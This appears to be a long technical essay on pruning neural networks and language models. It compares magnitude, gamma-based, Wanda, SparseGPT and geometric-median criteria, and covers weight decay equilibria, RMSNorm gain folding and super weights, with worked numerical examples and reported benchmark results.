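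The perpendicular gradient also makes the weight-times-gradient score misleading. If the layer standardises by the current batch, summing this product over all the weights of a normalised filter gives zero, however important the filter is. The loss stays constant as the filter shrinks and changes only when its weights are almost zero. This probably explains part of what Molchanov and colleagues saw on ResNet-18, where their score agreed much less well with measured importance when they computed it before a normalisation layer.

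### AdamW removes the gradient from the formula

Engineers train most language models with AdamW. This method divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that a weight moves by roughly η per step whether its gradient is large or small. For a filter with C weights, the squared length added per step is then about η²C, and the balance becomes

|w|² = ηC ÷ 2λ

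The gradient no longer appears in the formula for a filter's norm. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, every filter with 576 weights should settle at a norm of about 1.7. Filters in the same layer have the same number of weights, so the formula predicts the same norm for all of them, and any ranking among them comes from chance or from departures from the formula. Between layers, the predicted norm grows with the number of weights per filter. A filter with 4,608 weights should have a norm of about 4.8 under the same settings.

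An older variant, Adam with an l2 penalty, adds the penalty to the gradient before the division. Kosson and colleagues find that the norm then depends on the gradient again, through a cube root. The table shows how two changes affect the predicted norm.

| Training method | Filter's gradient 10 times larger | Decay 10 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | × 3.16 | × 1.78 |
| Adam with l2 penalty | × 2.15 | × 2.15 |
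| AdamW | no change | × 3.16 |

Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, tested how far this applies to language models. They ran AdamW on random numbers instead of gradients and compared the resulting norm with that of the last matrix in a real model during training. The two norms matched exactly with strong decay and stayed close with weak decay, so the real norm reflected almost nothing about the training text. The loss did push the norm up in one case, where the model had no other way to adjust its output scale and the training settings favoured a very small norm.

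Velikanov and colleagues also measured the norms of individual rows, each of which holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Ordinary training kept these norms nearly the same within a layer, but that doesn't mean the neurons were equally useful. When they gave each row and column its own learned multiplier, the row norms spread out and the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 32.0%.

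Weight norms also depend on the learning-rate schedule. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), they rose with the learning rate during warm-up and fell with it during the final decay. Runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay reached essentially the same loss, with norms roughly proportional to the learning rate. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports almost identical loss curves for runs that had quite different norms but the same ratio of learning rate to norm at every step.

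The formula isn't precise enough to predict the norm of a particular matrix. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the simple model of how norms evolve is inaccurate for real training, although its equilibrium is still informative. Norms also need time to settle. Kosson and colleagues found that when the learning rate falls late in training, the weights cannot decay fast enough to keep up. A norm may then reflect earlier settings, or even the starting weights.

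### Filters that decay to zero

A small norm is informative if the filter stopped receiving a gradient. Nothing then opposes the weight decay, which multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9, the norm halves about every 6,900 steps. Filters that still receive a gradient stay near their equilibrium norm, so those that don't end up with much smaller norms.

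*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) explains how filters can shrink away during training in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU. A channel with a positive gamma passes a signal only where its standardised value exceeds −beta ÷ gamma. If gamma is 1, beta is −2 and the standardised values follow a bell curve, the channel passes a signal at about 2.3% of positions. The filter learns only from those positions, but weight decay acts on it at every step. If the signal is rare enough or the decay strong enough, the filter and its gamma shrink towards zero.

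Mehta and colleagues counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its gamma was below 0.001. They trained a network with seven convolution layers on image tasks of increasing difficulty, using Adam with an l2 penalty of 0.0001. On the ten-class test, 70% of the filters were inactive. On a hundred-class test, 47% were inactive, and removing them cut 74% of the convolution weights while the error stayed at 36.6%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, at most 0.2% were inactive. Without any penalty or decay, no filters were inactive on the two smaller tests.

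The number of inactive filters depended as much on the training method as on the task. Plain gradient descent with momentum left no inactive filters at a comparable error on the ten-class test. Adam with an l2 penalty left the most, because it divides the penalty's effect by the size of the recent gradient, so the effect becomes strong when that gradient is tiny. Larger batches kept more filters active, since a large batch more often contains an image that activates a rarely used filter. On the hundred-class test, the inactive share fell from 57% with batches of 20 images to 29% with batches of 160.

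Mehta and colleagues counted similar numbers of inactive filters when they raised the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, so these filters form a separate group. They confirmed the counts by checking which channels never responded to any training image. An engineer should look for a similar gap between the low values and the rest, because ranking lowest doesn't show that a filter is inactive. Batch normalisation restores a weak signal to full strength, so a filter with a tiny norm but an ordinary gamma may be fully active.

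Removing an inactive filter is safe, but letting it decay during training may already have done damage. Filters that respond to few images decay first. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that deleting features specific to one class can badly hurt accuracy on that class while barely changing overall accuracy. Similarly, removing a rare binary predictor from a regression hardly affects the average error.

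### Network Slimming

If batch normalisation makes the filter's norm irrelevant, gamma seems a natural replacement, because it sets the channel's standard deviation before ReLU. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) ranks channels by gamma's absolute value. During training, a lasso penalty on all gammas pushes many of them close to zero. The method then removes the lowest-ranked channels, for example the bottom 70% across the whole network, and retrains what is left.

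Liu and colleagues explain why they use gamma instead of adding their own scaling factor. In a network without normalisation, training could shrink the added factor and enlarge the filter's weights to match, so the factor's size would not show how important the channel is. In a network with batch normalisation, the normalisation would cancel any factor placed before it.

On the ten-class image test, the method cut a VGG network from 20.0 to 2.3 million parameters, and the retrained network had an error of 6.20%, compared with 6.34% for the original. On the hundred-class test, removing 60% of the channels of a ResNet-164 raised its error from 23.37% to 23.91%. Both results follow a special training phase and retraining, so they don't show how well gamma would rank the channels of an ordinary network.

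### Ye and colleagues' method

Liu and colleagues delete channels whose gamma is small but not zero, which still relies on the assumption that channels with smaller norms are less informative. Ye and colleagues, working at about the same time, drive gammas to exactly zero by applying soft-thresholding after every gradient step. Suppose this moves each gamma towards zero by 0.005 and one gamma has reached 0.003. Soft-thresholding sets it to 0, whereas ordinary steps on the lasso penalty would move it to −0.002 and then back to 0.003.

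A channel with a gamma of zero outputs ReLU(beta) everywhere. It carries no information about the image, but the next layer may still rely on the constant. Ye and colleagues therefore fold it in before deleting the channel. The constant's contribution to a filter in the next layer is

c = ReLU(beta) × (sum of that filter's weights on the channel)

If the next layer has no batch normalisation, they add c to the filter's bias. If it does, they subtract c from the stored mean, which has the same effect.

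Folding is exact except at the edges of an image, where most convolution layers pad the input with zeros. For example, if a channel has a constant value of 2 and a 3 × 3 filter's nine weights on it are all 0.1, the channel contributes 1.8 in the interior. At a corner, only four of the weights fall inside the image, so the channel contributes 0.8, but folding still adds 1.8. Ye and colleagues correct such errors by retraining.

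The last technique from Ye and colleagues speeds up the pruning of networks that are already trained. They multiply the gammas by a number α, such as 0.01, and divide the next layer's weights by α. The smaller gammas reach zero in fewer steps, and Ye and colleagues reverse the scaling afterwards. They describe scaling only gamma and the weights, but in a ReLU network beta must also be multiplied by α, or the output changes. With this technique, pruning ResNet-101 took about 5 to 10 passes through the data, while training such a network can take more than a hundred.

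| Network and task | Parameters before | Parameters after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNet, ten classes | 1.99 million | 0.31 million | 89.0% correct | 89.5% correct |
| ResNet-20, ten classes | 0.28 million | 0.18 million | 92.0% correct | 90.9% correct |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 44.7 million | 17.3 million | 23.6% error | 25.44% error |

The ConvNet had more parameters than it needed. When Ye and colleagues pruned it further, to 0.21 million parameters, its accuracy fell to 87.6%. A network of 0.22 million parameters that they trained from scratch reached 86.3%.

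ResNet-101 pruned to 17.3 million parameters had a lower error than a standard ResNet-34 (25.44% against 26.8%), with fewer parameters and about the same computation. Pruned less heavily, to 23.6 million parameters, it had almost the same error as a standard ResNet-50 with 25 million (24.73% against 24.8%), so pruning a larger network gained almost nothing at that size.

These tests show that the whole procedure works, but they don't show how much the ranking by gamma contributes, because none of them compares gamma with another way of choosing channels under the same training. The method assumes less about gamma than Network Slimming does, since a channel whose gamma is exactly zero can be deleted safely, apart from the edge effect, whatever the other gammas mean.

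### Is gamma comparable across layers?

Ye and colleagues give two reasons for treating gamma as a measure of a channel's importance. First, every gamma multiplies a standardised variable, which in their view makes channels comparable across layers. Second, if the next convolution layer also has batch normalisation, changes of scale in one layer do not carry over to the next.

The second reason is correct, but it undermines the first. Multiplying all the gammas and betas of a layer by 10 makes every channel ten times as strong after ReLU, and so is every sum that the next filters compute. The next batch normalisation cancels this factor, so the overall size of a layer's gammas is arbitrary.

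Suppose one layer has gammas of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and another has 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05. Removing the three channels with the smallest gammas deletes the whole second layer. If we multiply the second layer's gammas and betas by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the three smallest gammas are now 0.1 and 0.6 from the first layer and 0.5 from the second.

Each channel in a layer can be rescaled separately. If one channel's gamma and beta are multiplied by 100 and the next layer's weights on that channel are divided by 100, the next layer receives the same sums, even before its batch normalisation. This is the same rescaling as for ReLU neurons, with gamma and beta in place of the incoming weights. Ye and colleagues use it when they scale by α.

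The lasso penalty on gamma has the same defect they found in other penalties. Dividing all of a layer's gammas and betas by 10 cuts its penalty to a tenth without pruning any channel, and only ε limits how far this rescaling can go. The method still prunes because soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from every gamma in a layer, so the smallest reach zero first. Which ones are smallest depends partly on where training started.

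Real networks can't be rescaled as freely as this suggests. In a ResNet, the last layer of a block adds its output to a skip connection, so scaling that layer alone changes the result. AdamW also tends to hold the next layer's weights at a common size, so the differences between channels appear in gamma. Ranking channels by gamma is therefore more plausible within one layer than across the whole network. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) still says that gamma determines a channel's importance because it multiplies every pixel.

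### Gamma needs beta

Even with a fixed scale, gamma measures only how much a channel varies before ReLU. Beta determines how much of that variation passes through ReLU. The table shows three channels, assuming that the standardised values follow a bell curve.

| Channel | Gamma | Beta | Share of zero outputs | Mean output | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −5 | 99.99997% | almost 0 | 0.0001 |
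| Q | 0.01 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0.01 |
| R | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Ranking by gamma would remove Q first, then R, and keep P. But P is almost always off, so the engineer can delete it. R is the only channel that gives the next layer much information about the image.

Q is nearly constant, so the engineer can remove it too, but only if its constant value is folded into the next layer. Suppose a filter in that layer has weights on Q that add up to 0.5. Deleting Q without correction lowers that filter's sum by 1 at every position. Folding in the constant leaves an error of at most about 0.005 at a typical position. If the next layer has batch normalisation, recomputing its stored mean on calibration data (a small sample of inputs) corrects the shift.

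In *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks*, Kang and Han (2020) criticise Network Slimming for ignoring beta, which they consider one reason accuracy often drops so much right after pruning. They calculate the probability that a channel's value before ReLU is below a threshold near zero, and remove the channel if that probability is high enough. Their training loss adds a penalty of beta + s × |gamma|, where s is a constant, which pushes channels towards being off.

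This criterion correctly removes P and keeps R. It also keeps Q, because Q's output is never near zero. Training with the penalty on beta should make channels like Q rarer, but applying the criterion to a finished network would not remove them.

The standard deviation after ReLU identifies both P and Q. Asiaee's score for whole neurons multiplies the output variance by the squared outgoing norm, and gamma and beta give a rough estimate of that variance without any data. Including the outgoing norm also cancels any rescaling between gamma and the next layer's weights. To compare channels across layers, the engineer can divide each outgoing weight by the stored standard deviation of the filter it belongs to, which removes the layer's arbitrary scale.

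All these estimates assume a bell curve, and that assumption is their weak point. It implies that P responds at about one position in 3.5 million. If we know only the mean and variance, a standardised value could exceed 5 at up to 1 position in 26, or 3.8%. That would require a lopsided distribution, which a channel that detects a rare object may have. Running calibration data through the network would show how often P responds, provided the sample contains the rare object.

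### Folding RMSNorm gains

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass a vector from block to block. In the usual design, each block first normalises this vector, often with RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gamma, which papers on language models often call a gain. The result goes directly into one or more weight matrices.

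A weight matrix that takes the normalised vector as input multiplies each coordinate by one column. Doubling the coordinate has the same effect as doubling the column, so an engineer can multiply every column by its gain and set all the gains to 1. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) does this before compressing a model, and *QuaRot* (2024) does it before rounding weights and signals to 4 bits. Several matrices usually take the same normalised vector as input, such as the three that compute queries, keys and values for attention, and the columns of each must be multiplied by the gains.

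LayerNorm takes slightly more work because it also subtracts the vector's mean and adds an offset, beta. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the formulas. The gains and the mean subtraction go into the matrix, and beta times the original matrix goes into the bias.

Folding can reverse a ranking. Suppose one column has a norm of 5 and a gain of 0.1, and another has a norm of 0.5 and a gain of 2. The first looks ten times as important before folding, but the folded norms are 0.5 and 1. Row norms can change order too, because different neurons put their large weights on different coordinates. The folded norms are the better guide because they describe what the matrix does to the normalised vector. They also include the gains, which Velikanov and colleagues found training can adjust freely. In their experiments, the gains adapted to the data while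 the matrix norm stayed near the value set by noise and decay.

Ashkboos and colleagues prove that once a transformer's RMSNorm gains are folded in, rotating the vector that passes between blocks does not change the output, provided the matching rotation is applied to every matrix. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number. When the gains are still separate, the result holds only if they are all equal, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out.

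Rotation leaves the norm of each row in these reading matrices unchanged but mixes their columns. A neuron with weights 3 and 0 on two coordinates has weights of about 2.12 and 2.12 after a rotation by 45 degrees. The engineer could delete the second weight before the rotation without changing the neuron's output, but neither weight is small afterwards. Rotation can also make coordinates easier to delete. *SliceGPT* runs calibration data through the model, rotates the vectors so that some coordinates carry very little signal, and deletes those coordinates. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of the model's performance on tasks it had no special training for.

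Folding RMSNorm's gain into the next weight matrix does not by itself make the column norms comparable. RMSNorm fixes the size of the whole vector but, unlike batch normalisation, not the variance of each channel, so some coordinates can still be much larger than others. If one coordinate is typically 50 times as large as another, its column can have a fiftieth of the norm and contribute as much to the output.

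## Accounting for the size of the signal each weight receives

A weight adds its value times its input to its neuron's sum, so a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small input. Ranking weights by magnitude alone does not account for input size.

Take a neuron with four inputs. The input size in this table is the root mean square over a sample of data.

| Weight | Input size | Magnitude × input size |
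|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

Removing the two weights smallest in magnitude deletes 0.02 and 0.1, while removing the two with the smallest products deletes 0.1 and −0.8, the largest weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, the mean squared change in the neuron's sum is 4.09 for the choice by magnitude and 0.25 for the choice by product. This is the same calculation as for removing features from a linear regression without refitting, with the neuron's sum in place of the prediction.

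### Neurons that never fire

Large weights can also have no effect. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights of 6 and 8 and a bias of −30, and its inputs always lie between 0 and 2. Its sum never exceeds 12 + 16 − 30 = −2, so it outputs 0, and removing it changes nothing as long as the inputs stay in that range. Yet its incoming norm is 10, and if its outgoing weights are also large, it would rank as important even by the product of the two norms.

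If a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights always multiply 0, so a score that includes the input is zero for all of them. Its incoming weights still get high scores because they multiply ordinary inputs. An engineer who wants to delete whole neurons therefore has to measure their outputs as well as their inputs, on data varied enough to show that a neuron never fires.

Removing neurons with weak outputs can still harm a model. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed neurons from LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, starting with those whose outputs had the lowest mean square. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).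 Removing 10% of the neurons raised perplexity from 5.68 to 16.43, and removing 20% raised it to 98. LLaMA's neurons have smooth gates, so they seldom output exactly zero. The mean square of a neuron's output also doesn't include the outgoing weights, which can amplify a weak signal.

### Outlier features in language models

Input sizes differ widely in language models. The vector that passes between the blocks of a transformer has thousands of coordinates, or features. Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest. These outliers stay in the same coordinates, and setting them to zero badly damages the model's predictions.

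RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same number, so these differences remain unless training happens to give the outlier a small gain.

The largest channel is not equally important in every model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a single channel in LLaDA-8B that is up to five times as large as the next outlier and stays large throughout the text. Removing it destroyed the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems on a small test. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on the same test by only about 4%, to 79%.

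### Wanda

Sun and colleagues designed their pruning method, Wanda, with outlier features in mind. It scores each weight by

|weight| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the l2 norm of the weight's input over all tokens in the calibration data. To prune a layer by half, the engineer runs 128 passages of web text through the model, records the norm of each input and computes the scores. For each neuron separately, the engineer then sets the lower-scoring half of its incoming weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The next layer's input norms come from the model as pruned so far. Apart from running the text through the model, scoring all of LLaMA-7B took about half a second.

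Rescaling doesn't change the ranking when weights are compared only within one neuron. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by α multiplies all their scores by α, so their order stays the same. Dividing its outgoing weights by α to compensate leaves their scores unchanged, because the neuron's output is α times larger. Folding an RMSNorm gain into the next matrix also moves a factor from the input to the weight without changing their product, which is the score.

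The disadvantage is that Wanda removes the same share of incoming weights from every neuron, whether the neuron is essential or never fires.

Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of comparison group matters by pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity without adjusting the remaining weights. Perplexity was 5.68 before pruning, and the table gives the perplexity afterward.

| Weights compared within | Magnitude | Wanda |
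|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Each output (one neuron's incoming weights) | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Each input (all weights on one input) | 8.86 | 8.86 |

Weights on the same input share an input norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically. Of the three groupings, grouping by input worked by far the best for magnitude, so most of the damage from ranking by magnitude across a whole layer seems to have come from comparing weights on inputs of different sizes. An engineer without calibration data can avoid such comparisons by removing the same share of weights from every input, although this result covers only one model.

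Grouping by output also worked better than grouping by layer on two older model families, OPT and BLOOM, but grouping by layer was slightly better on two image networks. Wanda still beat magnitude pruning there, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity.

### SparseGPT and correlated inputs

Wanda scores each input separately, so its scores don't reflect whether other inputs carry the same signal. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) accounts for this by applying Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. It minimises the squared change in the layer's outputs on calibration data rather than the change in the model's loss. That squared change is quadratic in the layer's weights, so the formula for deleting one weight and adjusting the others is exact.

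The calculation uses a table H, which holds the sum of products over all tokens for every pair of inputs. Every neuron in the layer has the same inputs and therefore the same H. The score of a weight on input j is

weight² ÷ [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

In practice, the method adds a small constant to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists.

If the products of different inputs add up to zero, only the diagonal of H remains, and it contains the squared input norms. Each diagonal entry of the inverse is then 1 ÷ ‖Xⱼ‖², and the score becomes

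weight² × ‖Xⱼ‖² = (|weight| × ‖Xⱼ‖)²

This is the square of Wanda's score, so both methods rank the weights identically, as Sun and colleagues point out. If all inputs also have the same norm, both rank them by magnitude. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the same condition for magnitude pruning to minimise the error in a layer's outputs. In its tests on Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning did more damage than Wanda or SparseGPT in every layer.

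The three-predictor regression example shows that accounting for correlations between inputs can change which weights a method deletes. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 on standardised inputs, where the first two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the third is uncorrelated with both. If two weights must be deleted, Wanda deletes 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a mean squared error of 0.34 in the neuron's sum. SparseGPT deletes 1 and 0.3 and raises the remaining weight from 0.5 to 1.49, which gives an error of 0.11.

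SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order, and each score depends on how well later inputs can replace the current one. The three scores in this example are about 0.02, 0.25 and 0.09. The second weight scores high because the first input comes earlier and can no longer make up for the loss of the second. This keeps the method from deleting both correlated inputs.

The fixed order also reduces the computation. Pruning removes different weights from each neuron, so an exact adjustment would require a separate matrix inverse for every neuron. Because the method adjusts only the weights on later inputs, all neurons can use the same sequence of inverses. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on a single GPU.

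SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 inputs. If it chose within one input at a time, all the weights it compared would have the same [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, so it would again rank them by magnitude.

### How badly magnitude does without retraining

Pruning OPT-175B to 50% sparsity by magnitude raised its perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. Pruning it to the same sparsity with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 8.21, slightly better than before pruning. Magnitude pruning kept the model accurate only up to 10% sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh contrast this result with smaller image networks, which usually lose very little accuracy at 50%.

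Pruning harmed the LLaMA models less. Sun and colleagues pruned them to 50% sparsity without retraining and measured their average accuracy on seven language tasks, given here in per cent.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.21 | 54.94 |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.67 | 66.30 |

Magnitude pruning failed at much lower sparsity on other models. At 20% sparsity, it raised the perplexity of OPT-13B from 10.13 to about 9,000, whereas pruning with Wanda gave 10.07.

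Very high perplexities show that a model has failed, but they are a poor measure of how badly. Frantar and Alistarh report a perplexity of 193 for OPT-125M after magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity, while Sun and colleagues report about 7,000, although both give 27.66 for the unpruned model.

The gap persists in newer models. Peiqi Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, report these perplexities at 50% sparsity:

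| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 310.68 | 9.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 10.58 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 395.41 | 10.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.02 | 19.22 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 | 734.04 | 5.22 |

A larger model is not reliably safer to prune by magnitude, since the largest Qwen2.5 model did worst.

Wanda and SparseGPT also fail when they remove too many weights at once. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.47 in their tests before pruning. At 70% sparsity, perplexity was about 50,000 with magnitude pruning, 77 with Wanda and 28 with SparseGPT. At 90%, it was 6,477 with Wanda and 1,369 with SparseGPT. Their own method, which scores each weight by its magnitude times its average absolute gradient, reached 21 at 90% by removing weights in 32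 stages and training a small number of the remaining weights after each stage.

Most of magnitude pruning's disadvantage at 50% sparsity disappears after the remaining weights are adjusted. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), magnitude pruning gave one Qwen2.5 model a perplexity of 569. Adjusting the remaining weights on calibration data to reproduce the original model's internal outputs reduced this to 7.94, compared with 7.41 for SparseGPT after the same adjustment. Deleting the weights that magnitude selected was therefore harmful when the rest stayed fixed, but the remaining weights could largely replace them once adjusted. In image networks, retraining also hid large differences in the immediate damage from pruning.

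### Can outliers inflate the score?

Peiqi Yu and colleagues object that one very large input raises the scores of all the weights on it, including unimportant ones. They instead use the square root of the input's standard deviation in place of its norm, so an input with a standard deviation of 100 counts 10 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1, rather than 100 times. They also lower the scores of an input's weights when those weights vary widely.

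This change alone had little effect. At 50% sparsity, it reduced perplexity from 6.42 to 6.32 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 5.46 to 5.43 for LLaMA-2-13B. Rescaling the remaining weights to restore their original spread lowered perplexity further, to 6.19 and 5.32. The rescaling doesn't depend on how the engineer chose which weights to keep, so its benefit isn't evidence that Wanda's scores were inflated. A small weight on a large input does change the neuron's sum by the product of the two.

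The objection is stronger for an input that is large but almost constant. Suppose one input has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Wanda multiplies weights on the first input by about 100 and weights on the second by about 5, even though the first contributes mostly a constant, which a bias could replace, and the second carries more information about how tokens differ.

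*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) bases a family of scores on such differences. The simplest version pairs tokens at random, subtracts one token's inputs from the other's, and replaces Wanda's input norm with the norm of the differences. Apart from a constant factor, this measures how much each input varies around its mean, so the multipliers in the example become 1 and 5. A more detailed version selects, for each neuron, the pairs of inputs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs. Both versions consistently beat Wanda on Llama 2 models at sparsities from 50% to 75%. Kong and colleagues apply them only to the matrices that feed the feed-forward neurons, where some neurons give very different outputs for similar inputs.

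An engineer still can't ignore the constant part unless something replaces it. Deleting a weight of 0.02 on the near-constant input would shift the neuron's sum by about 2 at every token, and LLaMA's layers have no biases to offset the shift. When Kong and colleagues used only differences to build the table H for SparseGPT, the adjustment could become unstable, so they mixed in 1% of the original table. LLaDA-8B collapses without its outlier channel, which also behaves much like a constant bias.

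### Super weights

Magnitude also fails to identify which large weights matter most. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) describes single weights whose removal destroys a language model. It calls these super weights and reports at most six in any model tested. The table shows the results of removing them from Llama-7B.

| Removed | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
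| Nothing | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| One super weight | 35.14 | 1,211 |
| The other 7,000 largest weights | 69.22 | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone did not determine which large weight was essential to the model. But a super weight is unusually large, so ordinary magnitude pruning keeps it, and the finding doesn't show that small weights matter.

Super weights matter because of the signals they multiply. They sit in the matrix that converts the outputs of a block's feed-forward neurons into an update to the vector passed between blocks. In Llama-7B, one neuron in an early block sends a very large signal to the super weight, and their product creates a huge value in one coordinate of that vector. Skip connections carry this value through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight reduced the value by 75%.

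Restoring the huge value after removing the super weight brought average accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight also affects the model in other ways. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the removal, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Mengxia Yu and colleagues locate super weights by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where this matrix has an extreme value in both its input and its output. The positions of the input and output spikes give the candidate weight's column and row, respectively. They then remove that weight and repeat the search until the largest spikes are mostly gone.

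Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. In five, they removed weights at the published positions, and all five models collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951 (3,663-fold). In each of the other five, they removed the two largest-magnitude weights, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2%. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights (1.20) than OLMo-1B (0.83).

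Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not search the second group for activation spikes. It does show that choosing the largest weights is an unreliable way to find super weights. One of the unaffected models was Llama-3.2-3B, which Datta and colleagues nearly disabled by removing about 1,500 weights chosen by weight times gradient. That model therefore depends on a tiny fraction of its weights, even though removing its two largest had no effect.

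Stronger evidence that some models lack super weights comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched four such models for spikes and removed the candidate weights, and only Qwen3-MoE then stopped producing coherent text. Its super weights were in three experts that earlier research had found the model could not do without. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes such experts as common in openly available models, though each model has very few.

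Wesel's search covered only one type of matrix, and large spikes remained in the other three models, so critical weights could exist elsewhere. Some spikes seen with the original demonstration prompt disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in every one of 1,000 text samples. An engineer looking for super weights should therefore use varied prompts and confirm each candidate by removing it.

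Even a super weight may be replaceable if training resumes. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes removing a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

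## Ranking filters within a layer and across layers

Pruning by norm needs a cut-off as well as a ranking, and there is no sensible place to cut when the norms are nearly equal. Norms are also harder to compare across layers, because the typical size of a weight depends on the layer's width and initialization.

### Two conditions on the norms

*Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets two conditions for pruning filters by norm. The norms in a layer must be spread widely enough for a cut-off to separate the filters to keep from those to remove. The smallest norms must also be close to zero, because a filter with a smaller norm than the others may still contribute a lot.

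Trained networks often fail to meet these conditions. In the last convolution layer of a ResNet-18, most norms lay between 0.8 and 1.0 and the smallest was about 0.8, so the layer met neither condition. In the last convolution layer of a ResNet-110, the norms spanned only about 0.3, and only one filter had a norm near zero.

The first layer of the ResNet-110 had many filters with norms of around 0.000001. This looks more like a layer where a small norm does identify unimportant filters than a case of too little spread in the norms, which is how He and colleagues count it. With weights that small, the ε in batch normalisation far exceeds the channel's variance, so the channel is almost constant. An engineer can remove the whole cluster after folding these constants into the next layer.

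### Removing the most replaceable filter

He and colleagues propose removing the filters that the others can best replace. They start from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. Calculating it exactly takes too long, so they give each filter a score instead:

score = sum of its l2 distances to all other filters in the layer

They remove the filters with the lowest scores, arguing that a filter near the centre shares most of its information with the rest.

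In this example, three filters receive the same three inputs, which are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. There is no ReLU, and the next layer adds the three outputs. The errors in the table are mean squared changes in that sum.

| Filter | Weights | Norm | Sum of distances | Error, rest fixed | Error, rest adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3.26 | 9 | 0.01 |
| E | 3, 0.1, 0 | 3.00 | 3.26 | 9.01 | 0.01 |
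| F | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 6.33 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by norm removes F, and no adjustment to the remaining weights can recover the third input. The distance rule removes D, and doubling E's outgoing weight repairs almost all the damage. Without that adjustment, removing F is the better choice. As with correlated predictors in regression, which one to remove depends on whether the engineer refits the remaining weights.

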